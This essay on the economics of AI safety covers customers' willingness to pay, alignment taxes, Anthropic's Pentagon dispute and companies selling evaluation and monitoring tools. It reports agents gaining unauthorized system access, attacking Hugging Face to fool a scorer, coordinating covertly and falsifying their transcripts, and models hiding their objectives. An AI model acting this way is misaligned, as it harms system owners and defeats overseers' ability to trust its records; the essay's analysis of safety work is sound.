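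Fable's biology classifiers mainly benefit strangers who might otherwise die in an attack, while the toxicologist's employer deals with blocked requests, delays and weaker answers. The employer could reasonably prefer a model without these classifiers, even if it would pay extra for one that made fewer mistakes about toxicology.

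## Whether customers pay more for safer AI

An accounting firm that lets an AI agent prepare tax returns might pay for three kinds of safety: protection for itself, so that the agent doesn't delete its files; protection for other people, such as clients whose records the agent might leak; and a lower chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Even if a safety measure of each kind were worth $10,000 a year to the world as a whole, the three would be worth very different amounts to the firm.

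| Danger | Total harm | Harm to the firm | Yearly chance removed | Worth to everyone | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the firm's files | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent leaks clients' records | $500,000 | $150,000 | 1 in 50 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| AI causes a catastrophe | $10 trillion | $20 million | 1 in a billion | $10,000 | 2 cents |

The figures are invented, but the reasons behind them apply generally. Clients bear most of the harm from a leak. In a catastrophe the firm can lose no more than the $20 million it is worth, and its subscription alone hardly affects how a developer behaves. Other firms would get the same protection without paying, so each has a reason to let others pay.

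Demand may not always weaken in this order. If the law required the firm to compensate its clients in full, preventing leaks would be worth the whole $10,000 to the firm. Some customers also care about strangers and would pay more than their own losses justify.

People can reasonably support safety rules as voters and still refuse to pay extra as customers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Supporting a standard in a poll costs nothing, and a mandatory standard binds every developer, so it gives people far more protection than one customer can get by paying extra.

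### What people say they would pay

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Six times, each person chose one of two invented subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then calculated the price cut that would increase a plan's appeal as much as each feature did.

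| Feature | Value per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | | 38% |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. In Zou's model, customers would split evenly between a plan without human review and an otherwise identical plan with it if the plan without review cost $11.20 more, so a company couldn't get everyone to pay that premium. At a $5 premium, roughly 56% would choose the plan without review.

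These payments are also hypothetical. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou mainly blames a lack of information, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, such as deleting their history. However, people who already care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone else might change less than Zou expects.

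The feature these users valued most, having no human reviewers, can conflict with other people's safety, because developers use reviewers partly to investigate misuse. Zou's plans didn't give a reason for the review, and people might object less if they knew it was meant to prevent crimes.

In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who liked automation were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent, while privacy concern made no significant difference. Among those willing to make a one-time payment, people who expected the agent to save them more money offered more. Those with greater privacy concerns also offered more, but the effect was about half as large. Respondents were asked what they would pay for an agent, not for a safety feature, so the results don't show how much more they would pay for a safer one.

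People pay for safety information they can rely on. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment with real money at stake, in which participants could bid for a label that revealed with certainty whether an AI system had data security problems. On average, they offered slightly more than the label was theoretically worth to them.

Food shoppers behave somewhat similarly. Andrews (2011), in *Study: Consumers Will Pay for Safer Food*, reports that Americans would pay more for verifiably safer food, but that the extra amount didn't rise in proportion to the severity of the illness avoided. If AI customers think the same way, a developer that prevents an accident 100 times worse can't expect to charge close to 100 times the premium.

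All of these studies concern harm to the buyer. They don't show what anyone would pay to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, which is what some of the most burdensome safeguards are for.

### InstructGPT and DALL·E 2

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that in 2022, human evaluators on average preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3's prompts included solved examples. That InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion weights, less than 1% of GPT-3's 175 billion. The prompts for the comparison came from OpenAI's playground, a web page where customers could try its models.

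This strengthened the commercial case for alignment, because such a small model costs far less to run. But the evaluators were choosing the more helpful answer, and the model would still often follow harmful instructions.

OpenAI's restrictions on its image generator, DALL·E 2, blocked some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike treats this as a possible example of customers avoiding a performance tax, but cautions that it is "only correlation" because the products differed in other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free and modify it, which would have attracted users even if it had the same safeguards as DALL·E 2.

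Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch. Neither comparison tests that figure. To test it, a company would have to sell the same model with and without a safeguard and vary the price difference.

### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company and has grown very quickly by selling to businesses. According to PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, and more than 1,000 of them each paid over $1 million a year. PitchBook also estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier, even after subtracting the revenue lost from customers who had left.

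Anthropic's commercial success does not by itself show that safety sells, because Anthropic also had one of the best products. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, PitchBook reports a score of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that cared nothing about safety would still have had a good reason to buy Claude to write code.

Consumers' habits also suggest that capability matters more. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of Zou's respondents, but it did best in coding, where it had 33% of tasks and its models had a strong technical reputation. If people chose it mainly because they trusted Anthropic with sensitive matters, it should have done especially well in personal advice and companionship.

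Trust may still help persuade customers to pay. Among people who ranked both assistants in each comparison, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. About 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's. But while 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, only 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it did the same, so Anthropic's reputation for safety probably isn't what attracts most of its users. Zou couldn't determine whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

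Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' trouble with Fable's data retention rule, which is a safeguard. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's growth slowed because its capability advantage shrank, and the safeguard slowed it further.

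Businesses can react strongly to a safeguard that inconveniences them, as they did to the retention rule. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to CX Today, and Anthropic changed the rule in less than three months. While designing the replacement, Anthropic spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

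These customers still accepted some safety measures. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's head of information security, said the bank had helped shape the new safeguards "because our industry needs them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The monitoring can detect stolen credentials, which would protect a bank directly. But Anthropic doesn't charge for it, so the bank's support doesn't show how much it would pay.

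Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers a cheaper choice. Among Zou's respondents, about 10% had used DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's open-weight model, in the past month, but only 0.6% made it their main assistant. If people cared only about price, open-weight models should take most of the market. DeepSeek's low share could reflect quality, habit or distrust, and the survey doesn't count businesses that download the weights for their own products.

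Businesses have become more careful about cost. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that Uber spent its whole AI budget several months into the year. Uber has since cut its cost per 1,000 model requests by almost 34% from the peak, though its usage has kept growing. A customer under such pressure is likely to question a safety surcharge unless it prevents another expense.

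A business can also choose an open-weight model for its own safety. If it runs the model on its own servers, it doesn't have to send confidential prompts to the developer. But the developer then can't monitor those prompts for misuse, so this choice may leave other people less protected.

### The Pentagon refuses a safety term

In 2026 the US Department of Defense refused to accept Anthropic's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept these two bans.

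Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, and Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

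The department ended the negotiations, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had already said in February that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

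Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon, calling one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, including work by contractors (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

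Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's arguments, including that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The department can exclude Claude unless a court overturns the appeals ruling.

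The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which takes in that much in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate of sales. The company could lose much more if other federal agencies and defense contractors stay away. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra contractual protection. The warning doesn't establish how many customers have done any of these things.

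It is also unclear whether the refusal won Anthropic other customers. Its average monthly revenue roughly doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, so the dispute didn't stop its growth. But Anthropic released new models during those months, and businesses were spending more on AI coding. Claude ranked high on trust in Zou's survey, but the survey took place in June, after the dispute had become public, and has no earlier results for comparison.

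The two limits mainly protect third parties, so the department had little to gain from them. It also saw them as a danger to itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorized national security work. Such a customer can see a developer that insists on restrictions as less reliable than one that doesn't, and a discount might not change that view.

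Few customers have the Pentagon's power to punish a supplier, and its decision was also political, so the case is weak evidence of how an insurer or a hospital would react to a restriction. But it shows that a developer can lose the whole sale over a safety term, and possibly sales to other customers.

### Purchases after the agent incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added to public alarm about agents acting on their own. If customers will pay for safer agents, their purchases might have changed after these events.

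The spending data don't clearly show whether customers pay more for safer AI. Dotan and colleagues cite figures from Ramp, a financial technology company, showing that AI spending per employee dipped in August. Given the timing, the dip could have been a reaction to the incidents, but the same report says some large customers had become more concerned about cost. A fall in total spending can't show whether anyone switched to a safer product. That would require data on which developers, models and safeguards customers chose before and after July.

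The founders who spoke to Dotan and colleagues mostly treated the danger as a cybersecurity problem. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, said Modal was using the models to find weaknesses in its own systems, partly replacing expensive consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, a co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, said continuous security monitoring had become worth paying for.

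This demand for protection doesn't necessarily reward developers for making their models safer. A model that is better at hacking is also better at finding the security flaws hackers would use, so fear of dangerous AI can increase sales of more capable AI. Spending had also begun to rise before the summer incidents. Dotan and colleagues cite reporting that traced the rush for AI security tools to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in the spring. One founder said that many of the weaknesses these tools repair are in older systems, so Dotan and colleagues suggest that spending could fall again once companies have fixed them.

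### The case for a negative tax

If safety makes a product better, a developer doesn't need customers who value safety for its own sake. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that training from human feedback has already made products better in this way. GPT-4 was better aligned and far more useful than the pretrained model it came from. Every leading developer adopted the method, including some that, according to the essay, hardly cared about alignment.

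The essay's other main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. The essay credits o1's gains to a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The model became better at problems with many steps, and it scored four times as high on one test of resistance to harmful requests.

One commenter on the essay replies that the examples combine rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers could separate. People who rate answers usually reward both, but if a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less.

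Suppose a customer would pay $10 a month for a pretrained model, $30 for one trained only to be helpful, and $28 for one that also refuses dangerous requests. The refusals lower what the customer would pay by $2, so a developer interested only in profit would leave them out. This is easy to miss when helpfulness and refusal training are measured together, because the two combined add $18, which looks like a negative tax.

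The authors replied that some methods by their nature improve both safety and capability, so a developer couldn't easily keep one benefit and drop the other. Another commenter objected that even such a method carries a positive tax if the developer could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. The authors agreed that resources are limited, but said an alignment method might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability.

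A third commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the difficulty of building safe, very powerful AI. Alignment work could make today's products more useful even if the most powerful safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors accepted this distinction. If so, customers would pay for much useful alignment work but might not pay for the work that prevents a catastrophe.

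The argument for a negative tax is therefore most convincing for safety that a buyer notices. The accounting firm can see whether its agent follows instructions, and it will find out if the agent deletes a folder. But it won't learn whether the model would refuse to help a terrorist, because it will never make such a request. It would also have trouble detecting a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

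### Safety that buyers can't check

Even serious accidents may be too rare for a customer to measure. Suppose one agent destroys important records once in 10,000 tasks and a safer one does so once in 100,000. If the accounting firm tries each on 1,000 tasks, the first has a 90% chance of causing no accident and the second a 99% chance. The firm will probably see no accidents from either, so it has little reason to pay more for the safer one.

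When buyers can't distinguish safe products from ordinary ones, they offer a price based on average quality. Suppose a firm would pay $100 for an ordinary agent and $120 for a safer one, and making an agent safer costs the developer $15. With reliable information, both sides can gain from the extra safety. But if half the agents are safer and the firm can't tell which, it will pay $110 for any of them. A developer that skips the safety work saves $15 and still gets $110. As more developers do this, the price falls toward $100.

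A test helps only if it is accurate enough. Suppose half of all agents are safer, and the test classifies 90% of both safer and ordinary agents correctly. An agent that passes then has a 90% chance of being safer, so the firm will pay $118 for it, compared with $102 for one that fails. A safer agent passes 90% of the time and sells for $116.40 on average, while an ordinary one sells for $103.60. The safety work therefore brings in an extra $12.80, which is less than the $15 it costs.

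If a is the share the test gets right, the extra revenue in this example is

20 × (2a − 1)².

| Test accuracy | Extra revenue from being safer | After paying $15 for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | −$15.00 |
| 80% | $7.20 | −$7.80 |
| 90% | $12.80 | −$2.20 |
| 95% | $16.20 | $1.20 |
| 100% | $20.00 | $5.00 |

Safety pays for itself only if the test is right more than 93% of the time. The necessary accuracy also depends on how common safer agents are. If only one agent in ten is safer, a test that is 95% accurate adds just $12.11 in revenue, because about a third of the agents that pass are ordinary. A market with few safer agents can therefore stay that way even when customers want more of them and a fairly good test exists.

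The label in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* avoided this problem because it was always accurate. Independent certificates might partly serve the same purpose for AI, but the certifier would need a way to measure the property it certifies. Nolan reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, a developer could do expensive safety work in good faith and still have no convincing evidence to show customers.

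## Companies that sell safety tools to AI developers

Customers who can't check a model's safety have to rely on someone who can. Several companies now sell developers, and sometimes deployers, ways to check it.

| Product | What the customer gets | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do, or tends to do when it has a choice | Developers |
| Agent monitoring | Software that watches an AI agent's actions and flags or stops dangerous ones | Developers and deployers |
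| Interpretability | Tools that examine a model's internal calculations to explain its behavior | Developers, and some deployers |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that show how a model can fail | Developers |
| Security testing | Measurements of how well a model can hack, and help with protecting computer systems | Developers and deployers |

Marius Hobbhahn identifies these five fields as promising businesses in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want.

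### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a smaller group. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supported it that June and later recommended another $2,178,700 in funding. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, according to its *About Apollo*.

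In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. It explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led its seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take, but Apollo didn't disclose how much it raised. The money pays for building a product and isn't evidence of sales.

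Donors had paid for Apollo's earlier research, so the new company had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. Donations still support Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *Three kinds of competitiveness*, is the first of these directors. Independent directors can argue against a profitable decision, but with one seat out of three, or two out of six, they can't outvote the others. Apollo says it is working on further protections.

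The legal form may not make much difference. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay pointed out that ordinary companies already justify unprofitable choices as good for the long term, and suggested that investors might like PBCs less. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up that is a PBC, replied that no investor in its seed round had seemed to care.

A company that charges the developers it evaluates has a conflict of interest. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses any payment that depends on the findings, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo also takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

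Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such project, in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether the company's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. That is two person-years of work, or about $600,000 if an employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads. If six developers each bought one such project a year, the work would employ only 12 people.

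Apollo's other product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and could reach far more customers. Apollo plans to start with companies at the forefront of building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market.

### Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan

Goodfire sells interpretability tools. If a model gives a wrong answer about a drug, an ordinary test records the mistake, and developers can use an interpretability tool to look for its cause inside the model. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and OpenAI now uses its services.

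In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, and the nonprofits METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs, and will report their findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal.

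The $5 billion is a price OpenAI considered paying, not money Goodfire has raised or earned. If software companies sold for ten times their annual sales, Goodfire would need sales of $500 million a year to justify that price. Six developers would each have to pay it more than $80 million a year. OpenAI was probably more interested in Goodfire's researchers and methods, or in a much larger market later, than in its current sales.

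Irregular builds tests and products for the overlap between computer security and AI, and Gray Swan combines security with red-teaming. Security tools have a commercial advantage because many businesses already have a security budget. They are also less affected by changes in how developers build models. A bank has to control which files a model can open and which computers it can reach, whatever kind of model it is, whereas an interpretability tool might need rebuilding for a new design.

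### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn argues that some products can both make a profit and reduce the most extreme risks from AI. He means risks from AI that could do a safety researcher's job, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. The argument assumes that what suppliers learn from today's customers will still be useful when such systems arrive.

He gives two reasons to expect this. First, he thinks these future systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones, with larger training runs and longer tasks, so tools for testing or monitoring today's agents should only need adapting. Second, even if a future model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, it will probably still act through things people can read, such as computer code.

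Second, some ordinary problems resemble the extreme ones. Strict limits on access help a business stop an agent from leaking company secrets, and they also help a developer stop a scheming model from copying itself outside the developer's systems. Someone with a good method for interpreting or monitoring models can also apply it to failures that few customers worry about.

Hobbhahn expects this market to become very large. IT security is about 5–10% of the IT market, and he considers it plausible that AI safety will have a similar share of an economy that relies on AI. The share could be much lower if alignment is easy, or higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to using very capable systems.

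Anthropic's annualized sales were about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its customers spent another 5–10% of that on safety tools, suppliers would earn $3.4 billion to $6.7 billion a year, enough to support more than 200 companies with annual costs of $15 million each. But most IT security spending protects the buyer, so it is weak evidence of demand for tests that protect people other than the buyer.

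In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston also compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that made online business possible by making people trust it. Ralston has a financial interest in the comparison because he runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies that sell AI safety tools, including Apollo. He asks whether such companies can become profitable and last, and his answer, "They must," expresses a need more than a forecast.

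Hobbhahn also prefers companies because computing is expensive. He expects AI systems to do more of the work of designing tests, attacking models and reading agents' records, and thinks an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027. Investors can often provide that much faster than donors. He compares the field to solar power, where the work belonged in universities until the obstacle shifted from science to manufacturing, and then in companies.

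Hobbhahn sees problems with leaving this work to ordinary entrepreneurs, even if it is profitable. He thinks they would start too late, because extreme risks require protection before the first disaster, and would lack the necessary expertise. He also thinks they would be quicker than people who care about safety to abandon it for something more profitable.

He says he isn't fully confident in any of this, and that agent monitoring, his strongest example, is still unproven in practice. He also says that anyone who believes safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough should reject the argument.

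### How much carries over

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case for judging whether ordinary monitoring helps with worse dangers. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which had accidentally been made impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated by leaving messages in a system that supplied them all with software. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

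The agents also researched how to falsify their own records and found a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale.

A monitor built to catch accidental deletions might find nothing wrong in such a transcript. A supplier could fix this by recording commands somewhere the agent can't reach. Ordinary customers would benefit too, because a false record can also hide a costly mistake. This is the kind of overlap Hobbhahn describes. But a supplier would build this protection only if it expected deception, and a customer whose agents had made only honest mistakes would have little reason to ask for it.

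### What customers' feedback reveals

People who favor companies over nonprofits argue that customers correct mistakes faster than donors do. A nonprofit may apply for money once a year and spend the time in between on work that sounds good to funders. Even an excellent test makes nobody safer if no developer runs it. A company soon learns whether anyone wants its test, and it can also collect data on real failures.

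Critics reply that a company learns from its customers only whether its product solves their immediate problem. The company can get better at making something that sells without learning whether the product reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose agents accidentally delete something important once in 1,000 tasks, and deliberately hide what they are doing once in a million. A supplier that monitors 100,000 tasks will see about 100 accidents, but has a 90% chance of seeing no concealment. Its customers will ask for better protection against accidents, and its engineers will have plenty of examples to work from.

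A larger supplier has an advantage here. If it monitors 10 million tasks, it can expect to find about ten cases of concealment, if its monitor can recognize them. Few research groups could collect that many from real use. But the supplier also needs permission to study them. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building safety monitors, thought customers' privacy might be the hard part, since an example of misbehavior could include their confidential code.

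The same commenter worried that a "safety monitor" might simply make AI reliable enough for businesses to buy more of it. That would make AI companies more profitable and might speed up the development of dangerous systems. The commenter suggested asking whether an AI company that cared only about money would build the same product. Hobbhahn replied that monitors might well make AI more useful to businesses, but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. He judged the risk low compared with the benefit.

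Another commenter welcomed this extra usefulness as an example of a negative alignment tax.

### Drift towards more profitable work

Hobbhahn warns that a safety company can start with good intentions and get "pulled sideways". A company that sells safety tests to developers may find that they also want capability tests and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practices and earns rewards), and that these are more profitable. A company that makes safety monitors may find that customers will pay more to use them to measure what their models can do. If there are too few developers to support the business, a company may turn to ordinary business software with no clear connection to extreme risk.

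Each step is easy to justify. Selling training environments brings in money that could later pay for safety research, and building a monitor for billing errors might teach engineers to build a better one for scheming. Hobbhahn says such arguments are sometimes correct, which makes motivated reasoning hard to detect, and that this worries him personally.

One commenter thought he was too worried. Many successful start-ups change direction at least once, so the commenter recommended selling whatever customers want first and returning to safety with more money and a larger team. This could work, but after a few years the company would have employees who joined to build the profitable product and investors who expect it to grow. The founders would have to persuade both groups to support a less profitable safety product.

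Apollo's first product monitors coding agents, which many ordinary businesses use, and the company intends to sell to more businesses over time. But Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that its research has moved away from evaluations, which developers already buy, towards predicting whether future models will scheme. Evaluations are now the research team's second priority. A company guided only by sales would probably not make that change.

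### Six buyers and forty salaries

Having too few buyers is a serious problem for companies that sell safety tests. A hypothetical company with 40 employees who cost $300,000 each, plus $3 million in computing and office costs, would spend $15 million a year. If only six developers train models advanced enough to need its tests, all six would have to buy them, at an average of $2.5 million a year each, for the company to cover its costs at that price.

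If all six pay $1.5 million a year, the company earns $9 million and loses $6 million. To break even, it needs an average contract of

C/(n × s),

where C is its yearly cost, n is the number of possible buyers and s is the share of them that choose this supplier. With all six as customers, that is $2.5 million each. If a rival wins half of them, it is $5 million.

The table compares this business with two ways out. Each requires ten more employees, either to build training environments or to sell to businesses.

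| What it sells | Customers | Average contract | Revenue | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 6 developers | $1.5 million | $9 million | $15 million | −$6 million |
| Safety tests and training environments | 6 developers | $4 million | $24 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| Agent monitoring | 400 businesses | $60,000 | $24 million | $18 million | $6 million |

Investors' money can hide the problem for a while. If the first company raises $20 million, it can lose $6 million a year for more than three years, and may look as healthy as the other two until then. When the money runs out, it has to find more customers, raise its prices or change what it sells.

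The second company makes a profit but depends heavily on each customer. If two developers leave, its revenue falls by $8 million and it makes a $2 million loss. If two businesses leave the third company, it loses $120,000. Telling a customer something unwelcome is therefore a much smaller financial risk for the third company than for the second, which has to consider whether it could still pay its staff.

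A smaller organization could support itself by selling safety tests alone. Open Philanthropy once recommended $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year, for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI. The $9 million from the six developers would have covered that. Hobbhahn says that work that is profitable only on a small scale could suit a consultancy, a nonprofit or a money-losing division of a larger organization. It wouldn't attract investors who need fast growth.

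### Building the tool or buying the supplier

A developer can build its own tool instead of paying a supplier. If this takes ten engineers at $1 million a year each, it costs $10 million, compared with $2.5 million for a share of a supplier's work. The supplier is cheaper because it spreads its costs over six customers.

But a saving of $7.5 million matters little to a company with a computing budget like Anthropic's. It might pay more to build its own tool so that it can avoid showing outsiders its unreleased models, or so that the tool fits its systems exactly. AI-driven safety tests also take a lot of computing power. A developer can run its own models at cost, while a supplier normally has to buy access to them.

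A developer can also buy the whole supplier. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have gained a team that already knew how to examine models. Goodfire's other customers would have had to trust a competitor with their models' inner workings or find another supplier. Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, would presumably have made money from the sale, but a rival would have owned the company.

OpenAI was also in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. The report describes OpenAI as trying to develop a substantial cybersecurity business, which would compete with some of the companies that want to sell to OpenAI.

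Investors in a supplier can do well if a developer buys it, even if the supplier never made a profit. If developers bought the most successful suppliers, those developers' models would still improve. Everyone else would benefit less, because an acquired supplier can no longer check its owner independently.

Developers could also test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes an arrangement that would give each company a very skilled tester with a reason to look hard for faults. Each company would also have a reason to worry about what its rival might learn from the tests.

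A developer can't provide an independent opinion of its own work. Hobbhahn argues that outside companies would be useful even if developers did much more safety research, because the outside companies have "purer incentives". This is a good reason for a regulator or an insurer to want an outside test. A developer has the same reason only if someone it needs to convince will ask for one, so required audits could matter a great deal to these suppliers.

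Even then, the developer controls what outsiders can see. In September, Altman promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of this. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects those conclusions.

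By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. A supplier with six customers would find it much harder to refuse such terms than one with hundreds, and refusing would also mean learning nothing about OpenAI's models.

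### Competing with free work

Suppliers also compete with organizations that don't charge. METR refuses payment from developers for its assessments, while Apollo generally asks for a market fee. OpenAI chose both for the same program. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a third project at OpenAI, a six-week review of its internal alignment tests. Transluce also makes Docent, a tool for analyzing agents' behavior. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute makes Inspect, a widely used tool for running evaluations. Hobbhahn thinks companies could have built Docent and Inspect, but a company that tried now would have to persuade customers to pay for something better.

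Organizations that do safety work for free can't do all of it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. Nonprofits choose projects by importance, so they may not have time for a developer that wants a routine test within days. This leaves room for companies to sell safety work, though perhaps not the most interesting kind.

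Developers can also include for free what a supplier sells. Anthropic already includes automated monitoring for serious misuse in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its free system for business customers. A start-up that sells monitoring to those businesses has to offer something more, such as covering agents from several developers in one place or looking for failures that a developer might prefer not to publicize. A bank that uses agents from three companies might well pay for such a product, but a small business with one agent probably wouldn't.

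### Grants and the Hugging Face investigation

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked outsiders to study what its agents had done. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working as a METR contractor, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

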